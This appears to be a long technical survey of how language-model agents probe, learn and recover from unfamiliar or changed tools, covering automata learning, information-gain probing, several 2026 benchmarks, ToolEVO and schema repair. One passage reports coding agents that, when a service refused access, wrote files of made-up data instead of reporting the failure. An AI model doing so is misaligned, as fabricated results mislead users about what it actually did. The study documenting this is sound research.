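Protocol reverse engineering means working out the rules by which programs exchange messages. In 2015, Joeri de Ruiter and Erik Poll applied active automata learning to TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Before a client and server send data over TLS, they exchange a fixed series of messages to agree on keys. De Ruiter and Poll wrote a translation layer that turned abstract inputs into real TLS messages, then learned a state machine for each of nine implementations. The models had 6 to 16 states, small enough for a person to inspect.

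Three of the nine implementations had new security flaws. In the model learned from Java's implementation (version 1.8.0.25), the normal series of messages led to the state where the programs exchange data, but so did a second path that shouldn't have existed. An attacker could use that path to make the client and server treat their connection as secure while anyone on the line could read and alter the data. Java's developers released a fix, which de Ruiter and Poll confirmed by learning a model of version 1.8.0.31.

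Ordinary use of the software would probably never have exposed the second path, because correctly written clients send the messages in the right order. A miner that learned only from their traffic would have had no evidence of the flaw. L* found it because it also tries sequences that those clients would not send.

Learned models can also show whether two versions of a program behave alike. At Philips, Schuts and colleagues learned separate models of an old control component and its replacement, then used software to search for input sequences on which the models differed. They ran each sequence on the real components to check whether the difference was real or came from an error in a model. This exposed faults in both components before the company integrated the replacement. But both versions had to be available for testing, which is rare with hosted tools.

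### What language models can borrow

A language model needs far fewer calls than L* because it starts with relevant knowledge. L* has to test whether `read` works before `open`, and whether it still fails after a failed `close`. A model has seen thousands of file interfaces and can guess the answers. It could use its few trial calls to test less predictable behaviour, such as a read limit, and choose the calls it expects to reduce its uncertainty most (those with the highest information gain). DRAFT makes at most five calls per tool, while L* needed 59 sequences to learn a tool with three possible calls and no arguments.

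The drawback is that the model's guesses can be wrong, like the default assumption that January is month 1, and it has no procedure guaranteed to correct them eventually. L* starts with no such assumptions and will reach the correct machine if it keeps receiving counterexamples.

Some parts of the older methods would transfer easily. An agent could keep its failed calls as well as its successful ones, since a failure can rule out an explanation that fits every success. It could also check whether calls with the same arguments get the same response. If they don't, the tool may have a hidden state, such as a quota, and the agent should look at what it did before each call. A language model that only summarises successful calls would probably miss the inconsistency.

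The random-testing guarantee also applies to tool descriptions written by language models, because it doesn't depend on how the description was written. If an engineer tests a description's predictions on 299 requests drawn at random from real use and all of them are right, the engineer can be 95% confident that the description is wrong for at most 1% of such requests. None of the documentation methods described earlier includes a test like this. It would take a lot of calls for a single tool, but it would be practical for a company whose agents make thousands of calls a day. The engineer would also need to see what each call actually did.

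Both L* and random testing assume that the tool stays the same. L* must also reset the tool to its starting state before each query, which is often impossible when calls have lasting effects. If the file tool's developers raised the read limit from two to five while L* was filling its table, some cells would describe the old tool and others the new one. L* cannot represent such a change, and it might add extra states to fit the contradictory results. A language model could repeat an earlier call to check whether the tool had changed.

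## Choosing probe calls that reveal hidden behaviour

An agent that can make only a few trial calls should choose the ones from which it will learn the most about the tool. Suppose the hotel also offers `list_bookings`, a read-only tool that takes a date in an undocumented format. The agent considers four rules equally likely: the tool accepts only day-first dates, only month-first dates, only ISO dates (year, month, day), or all three formats. The response shows only whether the tool accepted the date.

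| Rule | `05/05/2026` | `13/02/2026` | `2026-02-13` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day first | accept | accept | reject |
| Month first | accept | reject | reject |
| ISO only | reject | reject | accept |
| Any format | accept | accept | accept |

The tool would accept `05/05/2026` under three of the four rules, so a cautious agent might try it, but an accepted call would rule out only the remaining rule.

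### Expected information gain

The expected information gain of a call is the agent's uncertainty about the rules before the call, minus the uncertainty it expects to have afterwards:

```
EIG(c) = H(rules) − Σᵣ P(r | c) · H(rules | c, r)
H      = − Σₕ P(h) · log₂ P(h)
```

Here *c* is the call, *r* is a possible response, *h* is one of the rules, and H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. Entropy is 2 bits for four equally likely rules, 1 bit for two, and 0 when one rule is certain. In 1956 the statistician Dennis Lindley proposed the measure that this formula defines, and agent researchers still use it, for example in *Output Discipline Sets the Floor* (2026).

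In the example, the agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. The tool has a 3/4 chance of accepting `05/05/2026`, which would leave three possible rules (1.58 bits). A rejection would leave only the ISO rule (0 bits). The expected remaining uncertainty is 3/4 × 1.58 = 1.19 bits, so the call yields 0.81 bits of information on average. `13/02/2026` yields 1 bit because it leaves two rules whatever the response. Trying `2026-02-13` next separates whichever two rules remain, so these two calls always identify the rule. An agent that started with `05/05/2026` might identify the rule in one call but would need 2.25 calls on average.

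When each rule predicts one definite response, the gain equals the entropy of the response. A call that can only succeed or fail therefore yields at most 1 bit, and it yields the most when success and failure are equally likely. More detailed responses can yield more. Suppose `list_bookings` returned the date it had parsed, and the any-format version read ambiguous dates day first. The call `03/04/2026` would then return 3 April under two rules, 4 March under one and an error under another, for a gain of 1.5 bits. If the response showed only acceptance or rejection, the gain would be 0.81 bits, and no series of calls could show how an any-format tool reads ambiguous dates.

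The gain also depends on the agent's prior beliefs. If the agent is 97% sure that the tool reads dates month first and gives each of the other rules 1%, the gain from `13/02/2026` falls to 0.14 bits, so an overconfident agent would see little reason to test.

Unlike the learning algorithm L*, this calculation needs a list of candidate rules, and leaving the true rule off that list can do more damage. Suppose the tool reads dates day first but rejects any that are more than six months old. In December 2026, it would reject both `13/02/2026` and `2026-02-13`, and the agent would conclude with complete certainty that the tool reads dates month first.

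### Scoring a short list of calls

An agent usually can't score every possible call, so it needs a short list of candidates. In *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026), a language model playing Twenty Questions proposes up to 15 yes-or-no questions, and the software scores only those.

*HESP* (2026) describes an agent that investigates alerts. The agent's software divides each probe's expected information gain by its cost and runs the highest-scoring probe, even if the language model proposed a different one. For `book_room`, the cost would have to include the risk of an unwanted booking.

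*Output Discipline Sets the Floor* treats the simpler policy of asking about whatever information is still missing as a rough version of the same calculation. This often works, but an unpredictable response isn't necessarily informative. An agent can't predict the reference number of its next booking, but it learns nothing about date formats from seeing that number.

### How well models choose for themselves

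Most agents make whichever call seems sensible next, without calculating information gain. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) measured how informative such choices are in a game where the player must discover a hidden rule about arrangements of coloured blocks, such as "odd number of pieces", by building new arrangements and learning whether each one fits. Agents using GPT-5-mini (August 2025) chose arrangements that yielded almost no information. The simplest of these agents won 44.5% of its games. People played a subset of the same games and won 73.3% of them.

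In *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025) compared learning from random examples with learning from examples the model chooses. They gave GPT-4o three kinds of black box (a system with hidden workings): 100 short programs that process lists of numbers, 46 rules for generating strings of letters, and equations with hidden weights that determine which of two baskets of goods a customer prefers. GPT-4o either read up to 100 random examples, or read 10 and then made as many as 50 queries of its own.

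GPT-4o stopped improving after about 10 random examples. A Bayesian program, which updates the probability of each candidate rule after every example, kept improving, but it had the advantage that its candidates included the true rule. When GPT-4o chose its own queries, it also kept improving on all three kinds of black box. In one case, the black box accepted strings with a number of As, the same number of Bs, and twice as many Cs. GPT-4o first supposed that the numbers of As and Bs could differ. It tested strings where they did, and the black box rejected them.

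The main failure was poor use of the evidence. Geng and colleagues examined 20 very low-scoring answers for each kind of black box, all from the tests with random examples. For the list programs, 17 of the 20 answers were too complicated. One program returned the third number in a list, but GPT-4o's answer sorted the list first, which the first example contradicted. For the equations, 16 of the 20 answers largely ignored the data.

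GPT-4o's queries weren't especially informative in themselves, since the Bayesian program didn't consistently learn more from them than from random examples. When Geng and colleagues gave the queries and responses to another copy of GPT-4o, it scored lower than the copy that had made the queries. Llama-3.3-70B also did better with its own queries than with GPT-4o's.

Geng and colleagues conclude that models benefit from testing and refining their own hypotheses. But the difference between the two copies of GPT-4o could come partly from the written analysis that the first copy produced between queries, which the second copy also lacked. Letting the model analyse the evidence freely before choosing queries raised its score from 43.4 to 50.8 on the list programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on the letter strings.

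Choosing queries didn't help GPT-4o with a fourth kind of black box, a board game with an unknown winning condition. For each query, it had to invent a board position, choose a move and predict the result. An agent may have similar trouble with a tool that needs a long, carefully structured input before it returns anything useful.

### RevengeBench: probing through an opponent

An agent can't always put a system into the state it wants to test. *RevengeBench* (Rahmani, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with 75 hidden programs that play five games, including poker and BattleSnake. A model had to write a program that made the same moves as the hidden one. In each of five rounds, it saw 20 games and could write up to five opponents as probes to draw out revealing behaviour.

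Rahmani and colleagues measured the difference between the two programs' moves on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored each model by how much of the starting program's difference it removed. In June 2026, the scores for 12 models ranged from 34% for GPT-oss-120b to 72% for GPT-5. Each score uses the model's best version of its program from any round. Depending on the model, the final version was worse than an earlier one for 16% to 55% of the hidden programs, so the scores partly reflect versions that the model had already replaced.

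For four of the models, Rahmani and colleagues also ran the test without probes. Probing reduced DeepSeek v4 Pro's average difference from 0.26 to 0.20 and GPT-5's from 0.16 to 0.15. The average barely changed for GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B.

Rahmani and colleagues conclude that probing helps models that are strong enough to use it and doesn't hurt the others. The evidence is fairly weak. DeepSeek v4 Pro gained the most but ranked only in the middle, and GPT-5.4-mini's difference in BattleSnake rose from 0.21 to 0.32 with probing. Each model had only one attempt per hidden program, and the results varied widely.

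The probes differed in quality. GPT-5 wrote a BattleSnake opponent that avoided walls and occupied squares, so that games would last longer and show the hidden program in more situations. GPT-5.4-mini often wrote an opponent that stayed still or did nothing. A static opponent can be a useful baseline, but it exposes few of the hidden program's decisions.

### HExA: learning how to experiment

A model can also learn from practice which experiments are worth running. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduced an agent called HExA and tested it on simulated physics puzzles. The agent places a ball so that its collisions achieve a goal, such as flinging another ball into a basket. It can inspect the scene and simulate a placement before committing to it.

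HExA works through a set of practice puzzles. After each batch, a language model compares the successes and failures and writes down useful strategies and recurring mistakes. HExA has the best of these notes in its context on later attempts. Chandra and colleagues then stopped updating the notes and tested the agent on new versions of the puzzles.

On the catapult puzzle, one of the two hardest, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 11% of new versions when it could experiment but kept no notes, and 83% with HExA. The average number of turns fell from 23.1 to 12.5. On the other hard puzzle, its success rate rose from 20% to 96%. With HExA, GPT-6 Astra's success rate rose from 6% to 100% on one of these puzzles and from 0% to 76% on the other. The agent had practised on the same kinds of puzzle, so these results don't show that it experiments better in general. With notes from easier puzzles only, Sonnet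 solved 44% of the catapult versions.

A recurring mistake was to assume the outcome would change smoothly and move the ball in small steps. In some regions, a tiny change produced a very different throw. HExA's notes recommended trying the midpoint between two placements when their outcomes differed sharply. In one case, the target was at position 3.50. A drop height of −0.5 sent the ball to 4.78, and 0.0 sent it to −0.92. The agent tried the midpoint, −0.25, which sent the ball to 3.29, close enough to solve the puzzle. Halving the interval isn't guaranteed to work when the outcome jumps, but it explores such a region faster than small steps do.

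Even with good notes from Chandra and colleagues, Sonnet still needed to experiment, but very simple feedback was enough. Across the two puzzles, it solved an average of 19% of new versions with the notes but no feedback, and 45% with extended reasoning as well. Learning only whether each attempt had succeeded raised this to 90%, and the full set of simulation tools raised it to 91%.

### ScrambleToolBench's tasks

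Toh and colleagues built a terminal with scrambled tool names for ScrambleToolBench. It is closer to ordinary tool use than these games are, and its 28 tools do jobs such as reading files, testing network connections and listing scheduled tasks.

An episode consists of five consecutive tasks. One task, for example, is to find an encrypted file, decode it, decrypt it and submit the contents. Each task needs four tools, and the agent can take up to 100 actions per task. The agent completes the episode only if it solves all five tasks. The field names in the responses are also meaningless, but they stay the same for each tool throughout the episode, so an agent can recognise a renamed tool by its response.

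Toh and colleagues added three further difficulties, separately and together:

- **Reassignment:** between tasks, seven of the 28 names move to different tools.
- **Random failures:** 15% of valid calls return a timeout.
- **Time windows:** in some tasks, a certain call starts a countdown. The agent then has ten actions to finish before the environment resets.

Each model attempted 20 episodes per condition. The table shows the percentage completed in August 2026, without any added memory.

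| Condition | Mean of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | 93 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Scrambled names | 32 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Scrambled, reassignment | 23 | 100 | 90 | 90 | 35 |
| Scrambled, random failures | 26 | 100 | 100 | 85 | 50 |
| Scrambled, time windows | 19 | 70 | 80 | 65 | 40 |
| Scrambled, all three | 3 | 0 | 20 | 25 | 0 |

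### Where the models lost ground

The averages only weakly support Toh and colleagues' claim that agents can map an unfamiliar set of tools but can't work out what has changed when the names move. They cite the fall from 93% to 3% as evidence, but scrambling accounts for 61 of the 90 points lost, before any name has moved. Reassignment alone lowers the average by only another 9 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 still completed every episode.

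The averages also understate how much reassignment lowered the scores of several models that had been able to learn the tools. Nine of the 15 models completed at most 10% of episodes with scrambled names, so their scores could not fall much further. The other six averaged 77% with scrambled names, 57% with reassignment added and 7.5% with all three difficulties.

Completion rates also depend on persistence. Whenever GPT-5.4 failed with scrambled names, it had ended the episode with actions still available, while Claude Sonnet 5 nearly always continued until it ran out of actions. All-or-nothing scoring also makes the combined result look worse. Under all three difficulties, Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 81% of the tasks but completed only 25% of episodes.

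Action counts are better evidence for Toh and colleagues' interpretation. In the episodes it completed, Claude Sonnet 5 used an average of 26 actions with ordinary names, 116 with scrambled names and 194 with reassignment. Per task, it also made 2.3 calls to names that no longer ran the expected tool, and Qwen 3.6 27B made 3.7. In one episode, a name that had run a file search began returning empty results because it now belonged to another tool. Qwen kept calling it with different search patterns and never considered that the tool had changed.

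The best models had less trouble with random timeouts. Claude Sonnet 5 immediately repeated 72% of the calls that timed out, while GPT-OSS 20B never did. But when names could also move, an unexpected result had more than one possible cause, and GPT-5.4 retried fewer of its failed calls, whether immediately or later (44%, down from 59%).

### What cycle tracing would save

The seven reassigned names form a cycle. If we label them A to G, the tool that was named A takes the name B, the tool that was named B takes C, and so on, until the tool that was named G takes A. Toh and colleagues describe a method for finding a moved tool that they call cycle tracing.

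Suppose the agent needs the file reader, which used to be called A. It calls A and recognises the response of the tool that used to be called G. That tool has moved, so another tool must now be called G. The agent calls G and finds the tool that used to be called F, calls F and finds the one that used to be called E, and continues in this way until it calls B and finds the file reader. This takes seven calls, six of them extra, since the last one does the work the agent wanted. The agent doesn't need to know how many names moved, or even that they form a cycle.

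An exhaustive search would also begin with A. The file reader is then equally likely to have any of the other 27 names, so trying them in random order takes 14 attempts on average and 27 at worst. The number of extra calls is the same, because the wasted call to A is added and the useful final call is left out. Cycle tracing therefore saves 8 calls on average and 21 in the search's worst case. The random search would need fewer calls than cycle tracing in 5 of 27 cases (about 19%).

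Each task needs four tools, and there is a 71% chance that at least one of them has moved, so cycle tracing would add an average of 4.25 calls per task. Toh and colleagues compare this with all the calls the models made beyond the five that a task requires (four tool calls and a submission). From the second task onwards, Gemini 3.1 Pro made 23.7 extra calls per task and Claude Sonnet 5 made 31.9, respectively 5.6 and 7.5 times as many as cycle tracing would add.

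These ratios overstate the effect of reassignment, because the models made some of the same extra calls when the names stayed fixed. Reassignment added 18.8 calls per task for Gemini and 20.6 for Sonnet, or 4.4 and 4.8 times as many as cycle tracing takes. Excluding calls that failed for reasons such as a missing file, the increases were about 12 and 15. A random search that kept a record of every tool it found would add roughly 11. The models' behaviour still looks much more like exhaustive search than like cycle tracing.

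Cycle tracing also needs a complete map of the old names, which the models didn't have. By the end of the first task, Gemini had got successful responses from about 21 of the 28 tools, and Sonnet from about 22. An agent that could recognise a random 21 tools, including the one it needed, could follow the whole cycle only about 13% of the time.

Toh and colleagues therefore also checked individual steps. After a model found that a name had changed, they recorded whether it called the next name in the cycle within three actions. Gemini did so 11.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for random choice, and a stored table of names and tools made little difference. Sonnet did so 14.1% of the time, compared with 10.6% for random choice. This is good evidence that neither model used the method reliably.

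A test that swaps the names of existing tools in a cycle is weaker evidence about real software updates. Developers remove operations, change data types and add required fields, but they have little reason to swap names this way. An agent would still need the more general skill of using one surprising response to decide where to look next, since that applies to many kinds of change.

### Why more reasoning bought more search

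Toh and colleagues also varied how much the models reasoned before acting. With reassignment, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's completion rate from 10% to 90%. All 18 of its failures at low effort came from ending the episode early. With more reasoning, Gemini kept searching until it found the tools.

Claude Sonnet 5 never ended an episode early, so it could improve only by making better use of its actions. These are its results with reassignment:

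| Reasoning effort | Episodes completed | Calls beyond the required five, per later task | Followed the next step in the cycle | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 60% | 38.0 | 14.0% | 13,274 |
| Medium | 95% | 31.3 | 11.9% | 9,741 |
| High | 100% | 31.9 | 14.1% | 11,652 |

More reasoning made Sonnet's search less repetitive, cutting its calls to names it had already explored from 164 per episode at low effort to 132 at high effort. The abstract's claim that extra reasoning only amplifies expensive brute-force search doesn't fit Sonnet, which made fewer calls and used fewer tokens per solved task. Gemini's token use per solved task hardly changed. But neither model came close to the 4.25 extra calls of cycle tracing, and Sonnet followed the cycle no more often at high effort than at low.

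The benchmark's generous limits may partly explain the inefficient search. Even the worst exhaustive search for one tool takes 27 extra calls, well within the 100 actions allowed for each task, so a more efficient method does little to help an agent finish. Efficiency matters more with time windows, because six extra calls might fit into ten actions but an average exhaustive search of 14 would not. When a window and a reassignment coincide, inefficient search can cause a failure, which may help explain the collapse under all three difficulties.

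Limiting the number of actions doesn't necessarily make models use them efficiently. *Resource-Bounded Discovery of Reusable Actions* (Klein-Seetharaman, 2026) gave five models 36 actions to open eight locked doors. They could collect keys at random, which takes about 30 actions on average, or combine two parts into a machine that makes any key, which can cut the total to about 17. Between 22% and 43% of the models' actions made no progress. Claude Opus 4.8 built the machine in three of eight episodes, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 built it in six. Eight episodes are too few to rank the models, but *Lomekwi* (2026) also found that larger models were often less likely to discover opportunities to build tools.

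More reasoning improves some kinds of inquiry. *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?* (2026) found that models with stronger reasoning asked yes-or-no questions with higher information gain, especially early in a game. In RevengeBench, GPT-5.5's average difference from the hidden programs fell from 0.12 at low reasoning effort to 0.08 at high effort.

One possible reason for the contrast is that a player in a guessing game already knows what kinds of answer to consider, and reasoning helps it divide them up. In ScrambleToolBench, the agent first has to suspect that the tools have exchanged names. Until it suspects this, the next call in the cycle looks no more informative than any other.

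## Recovering when a changed tool rejects the call

When a call returns an error, the agent knows that something is wrong. How much more it has to find out depends mainly on the error message, which may indicate only that the call failed, identify the field at fault, or include the name of the replacement tool.

### One failed call, three error messages

Suppose the hotel's developers replace `book_room` with `reserve_room`, which has a field called `check_in` instead of `date`. For now, calls to the old name still reach the new tool, but the tool rejects the old field. An agent with the old documentation tries to book a room for 25 April. It might recover like this, depending on the message:

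```
Failed call:  book_room {"date": "04/25/2027", "guests": 2}

"Request failed."
   book_room    {"date": "04/25/2027", "guests": 2}       fails again
   book_room    {"date": "2027-04-25", "guests": 2}       fails
   (agent looks up the current documentation)
   reserve_room {"check_in": "04/25/2027", "guests": 2}   works

"Unknown field: date."
   book_room    {"stay_date": "04/25/2027", "guests": 2}  fails
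   book_room    {"check_in": "04/25/2027", "guests": 2}   works

"book_room is deprecated. Use reserve_room,
 e.g. {"check_in": "05/30/2027", "guests": 1}."
   reserve_room {"check_in": "04/25/2027", "guests": 2}   works
```

If the error says only "Request failed", the agent can't tell whether the server is briefly down, the date format is wrong or the tool has been removed. "Unknown field" narrows the problem to a field name, and the agent can probably guess the correct one. If the error includes an example of a valid call, the agent only has to copy it and change the values.

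Canedo and Chethan (2026), in *Self-Reflective APIs*, compared three similar levels of detail. The test used a recipe service with house rules that a model couldn't easily guess, such as accepting only certain brands of gluten-free flour as safe for people with coeliac disease. The least helpful message reported only that the recipe had failed validation. A more detailed one explained that the recipe needed a specific certified brand, and the most detailed also supplied the brand's name in a machine-readable field. Each model made 30 attempts per level, with up to five retries in each. These are the percentages that succeeded in June 2026:

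| Model | Failure only | Problem explained | Problem explained, fix supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.0 | 60.0 | 96.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.7 | 46.7 | 86.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.0 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

Canedo and Chethan attribute the last improvement to the structured format, but only the structured messages contained the fix, so the content changed along with the format. In an earlier version, the plain-English messages accidentally included the fix too, and the two kinds of message did about equally well, although some of the task instructions also gave answers away. The information therefore probably matters more than the format. The agent's software also copied the suggested values into the next request, so the models didn't do all of the repair.

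Explaining the problem helps only if the model can work out the fix itself. One recipe task required scaling quantities exactly, which the model could do by arithmetic. The explanation alone led to 8 successes in 9 attempts, compared with 6 in 9 when the fix was supplied. On a second service, which handled refunds, the three models together succeeded 45.6% of the time with the bare error, 47.8% with an explanation and 100% with the fix. Some of those refunds needed an approval code, which a model can't work out from being told that it is missing. Canedo and Chethan treat the 100% with caution because they wrote both the refund rules and the method being tested.

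If the error message doesn't explain how to fix the call, the documentation may. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of tasks on business software, found that agents recovered from parameter errors 21.3 percentage points more often when they had documentation. After an error, stronger models tended to look for more information, while weaker ones relied more on repetition.

### Whether to repeat, correct or stop

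The right response also depends on the kind of error. If `reserve_room` returns "Service unavailable", the agent may only need to repeat the call. If it returns "check_in must not be empty", the agent has to correct the call. If it returns "Permission denied", the agent should stop and tell the user. When a tool has changed, the agent usually needs to correct the call, so an agent that mistakes the change for a temporary fault will waste calls repeating the same request.

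In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) found that open models often chose the wrong way to recover from an error. They first tested six models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Five of the six repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases, and corrected a fixable call in 2% to 80% of cases. When software moved the same error text out of the tool's result and into a separate note, these five models nearly always responded correctly.

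How the software adds the note also affects whether the model stops after an error it can't fix. Without a note, Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of these errors. When the software deleted the failed call and attached a note to the user's request, the model stopped after only 2%. When the software kept the failed call and put the note in a new message after it, the model stopped every time. In both cases the note included advice, such as to tell the user what had happened, so these figures measure how well the model followed advice, not how well it diagnosed the error.

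A model that doesn't stop after a rejected call may invent a result. Woo and colleagues had a coding agent fetch data from a service that refused access. Without the note, the agent wrote a file of made-up data in 33% of runs with Qwen3-8B and 50% with Qwen3-32B. With the note, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. However, six tasks per model is a small sample, and "access refused" is easy to recognise. On a benchmark with less familiar errors, the software identified the kind of error and gave the right advice only 29.8% of the time. It usually gave no advice.

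### ToolEVO: training on recoveries

A model can also learn to recover through training. ToolEVO (Chen et al., 2024; published 2025) gives a model outdated documentation and has it practise on tools that have changed. Its benchmark, ToolQA-D, has questions about seven datasets, including flights, coffee prices and Airbnb listings. GPT-4 created two new versions of the tools by altering their names, parameters and response formats. For example, `LoadDB` became `InitializeDatabase` in one version and `Init_DB` in the other. The prompt always describes `LoadDB`, whichever version the server is running.

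To find successful recoveries, ToolEVO uses Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many possible sequences of calls and spends more time on the promising ones. Each round has four steps:

1. The search follows the most promising calls so far until it reaches a point it hasn't explored.
2. The model proposes five possible next calls. If the last call returned an error, the model first considers what caused it.
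3. The search picks one proposal and lets the model continue to the end of the task.
4. The attempt scores 1 for success or −1 for failure, and the search updates the average score of every call that led there.

In the first step, the search chooses the call with the highest value of

```
PUCT(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))
```

Here *s* is the situation so far and *a* is a possible next call. Q is the average score of attempts that made this call, and P is the probability the model gave *a* beforehand. N(*s*) is how many times the search has visited *s*, N(*s*, *a*) is how many times it has tried *a* there, and *c* sets the weight of exploration.

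Suppose the search has visited a situation 9 times and *c* is 1. The old call has a probability of 0.7 because the prompt still describes it, but all 6 tries have failed, so its average score is −1. The corrective call has a probability of 0.2, and its two tries produced one success and one failure, so its average score is 0.

```
Old call:          −1 + 0.7 · 3 / (1 + 6) = −0.70
Corrective call:    0 + 0.2 · 3 / (1 + 2) =  0.20
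```

The search chooses the corrective call. If the attempt succeeds, the call's average rises to 0.33 and its PUCT value to 0.49, so the search will probably return to it. Before it had tried either call, the old one had the higher value because of its probability. The search therefore starts with what the model is inclined to do and moves away from it as failures accumulate. (Chen and colleagues set *c* to 1.25, which leads to the same choice here.)

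They built 20 of these search trees for each training question and kept up to four successful paths. This produced about 28,000 examples for Llama3-8B and 32,000 for Qwen2-7B, each from the model's own attempts. Fine-tuning then minimized

```
−log π_θ(y⁺ | D, P_c)
```

where *y*⁺ is a successful path, *D* is the task, *P*_c is the old documentation and π_θ is the model's probability for that path. At test time, the model answers without any search.

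### Results on ToolQA-D

The table gives the percentage of easy and hard questions each model answered correctly. For comparison, Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama3-8B on successful paths with the unchanged tools.

| Model | Unchanged tools (easy / hard) | Changes in ToolEVO's training | Changes new to ToolEVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 35.5 / 14.9 | 31.5 / 9.8 | 10.7 / 8.0 |
| Llama3-8B, trained on unchanged tools | 70.2 / 29.5 | 37.2 / 13.0 | 20.4 / 9.0 |
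| Llama3-8B, ToolEVO | 66.7 / 30.3 | 66.2 / 28.9 | 61.6 / 28.3 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 / 36.2 | 54.8 / 26.8 | 56.0 / 24.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2 / 45.3 | 63.5 / 35.0 | 60.2 / 32.1 |

Conventional training worked well until the tools changed. In a sample of 50 failures on the new changes, Llama3-8B kept calling the old tools in 78% with conventional training and 2% with ToolEVO. The contrast was smaller for Qwen2-7B, which scored 47.8% on easy questions with conventional training and 65.3% with ToolEVO.

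Without this training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost only a few points on easy questions but more on hard ones. All of these models date from 2024. Today's stronger models may need less training to cope with such changes, but we can't tell from the table how much less.

The benchmark's errors are also unusually helpful. When the agent makes a call to `LoadDB` that would have worked before the change, the error gives the replacement's name and parameter, with an example. After one change, the tool for running Python accepts code only if it begins with "The Python code is as follows:". An agent could hardly guess this phrase, but the example in the error includes it. By contrast, Yasmin and colleagues found that only three of 219 API providers announced deprecations in their responses to calls.

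Other errors in ToolQA-D give little information. If the agent gets a parameter name wrong, the server replies that it has filtered the action "due to some error in content" and suggests trying again. When Chen and colleagues removed ToolEVO's reflection on these errors, its score on easy questions under the new changes fell from 61.6% to 41.7%. ToolEVO therefore teaches the model to do more than copy the recommended replacement.

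The new changes also have a lot in common with the ones in training, although Chen and colleagues call the two sets completely different. Both sets rename the parameter `DBName` to `DatabaseName`, and both require Python code to begin with a stock phrase, though the wording differs. A model that had learned the pattern in one set would find the other easier to learn.

### SchemaShield-Lite: repair without training

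An agent's software can also help with repairs without changing the model. In October 2026, Chattopadhyay and colleagues described SchemaShield-Lite, which compares a call with the tool's current schema:

1. The model writes a call.
2. A validator checks the tool's name, the required fields and the structure of the arguments, and lists any faults.
3. If there are faults, the model receives the task, the tool's definition, the invalid call and the list of faults, and rewrites the call once.

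If the first call doesn't name a tool, the model gets an extra attempt to choose one before this repair. The validator checks calls against the schema, so it can catch a bad call to `reserve_room` before the call reaches the hotel.

On 200 BFCL tasks, Qwen3.5-9B made the right call in 58.0% of cases after the tools' interfaces changed, and in 80.5% with repair. Repair corrected 45 calls, but the model had also got 12 of these wrong before the change, so recovery from the change itself accounts for 16.5 of the 22.5 percentage points gained. Repair didn't break any call that had been right both before and after the change.

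In a separate run, the model scored 59.0% without repair, 61.0% with a plain retry and 79.5% with SchemaShield-Lite. Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that a second attempt doesn't explain the improvement. But the plain retry was a weak comparison, because it used the same prompt with randomness turned off, so the model was likely to give the same answer. In a better comparison, the model was told that its call was invalid and given a list of the available tools. It scored only 62.5%, which is good evidence that the details of the fault helped.

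Because the change was announced, the model's main difficulty was using information already in its context. In a related test where the repair step was told which tool was correct, the model did just as well without repair when it was given a compact summary of each tool with its current field names and types. The summary raised its first-attempt score to 81.0%, compared with 79.5% for the full repair process. Presenting tool definitions more clearly could therefore prevent many of these errors without a second call.

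The benefit also depends on the model. Repair raised the larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's score from 63.5% to 84.5%. It raised Llama-4-Scout's score only from 63.5% to 66.5%, because that model often failed to name a tool even on the extra attempt. GPT-4o-mini had little to recover, since the changes had lowered its score only from 86.5% to 84.0%.

### MCPEvol-Bench: valid calls, worse plans

An agent can still fail its task when it has current documentation and makes valid calls. For MCPEvol-Bench, Liu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite the servers' code in several rounds, with instructions to keep existing functions working. In July 2026, they gave 12 models 201 tasks on the original servers and on the servers after three and five rounds of changes. The agents had the current tool descriptions each time, and another model scored their work from 1 to 10.

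| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

Rejected calls explain little of the decline. For the three strongest models, planning and reasoning errors each rose by about a third, while invalid calls hardly increased. In one task, an agent had to find trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original server, it searched by city and found them all. When the description was reworded to recommend looking up station codes first, the agent did so and then searched between only one station in each city. Because every call was valid, it missed the other trains without receiving an error it could learn from.

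Adding a tool lowered scores by 0.96 points on average, integrating tools by 0.90 and rewriting a tool's description by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13 points, and removing unnecessary parameters made almost no difference. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also found that added tools hurt most. On a set of dialogue tasks, adding one similar tool lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score by 4.7 points, while renaming parameters lowered it by 0.7. By contrast, Chen and colleagues found that changed parameters hurt more than changed tool names when the prompt was out of date. A model can easily copy a new parameter name if it sees it, but has a harder time discovering the name on its own.

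Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 extra support on the most heavily changed servers. Its score rose from 6.24 to 6.60 when it reflected on its work, 6.52 when it planned ahead and 6.71 when it had a memory. Memory recovered almost half of the decline from 7.23. But they report these results only for the changed servers, and the same support might have helped just as much on the originals.

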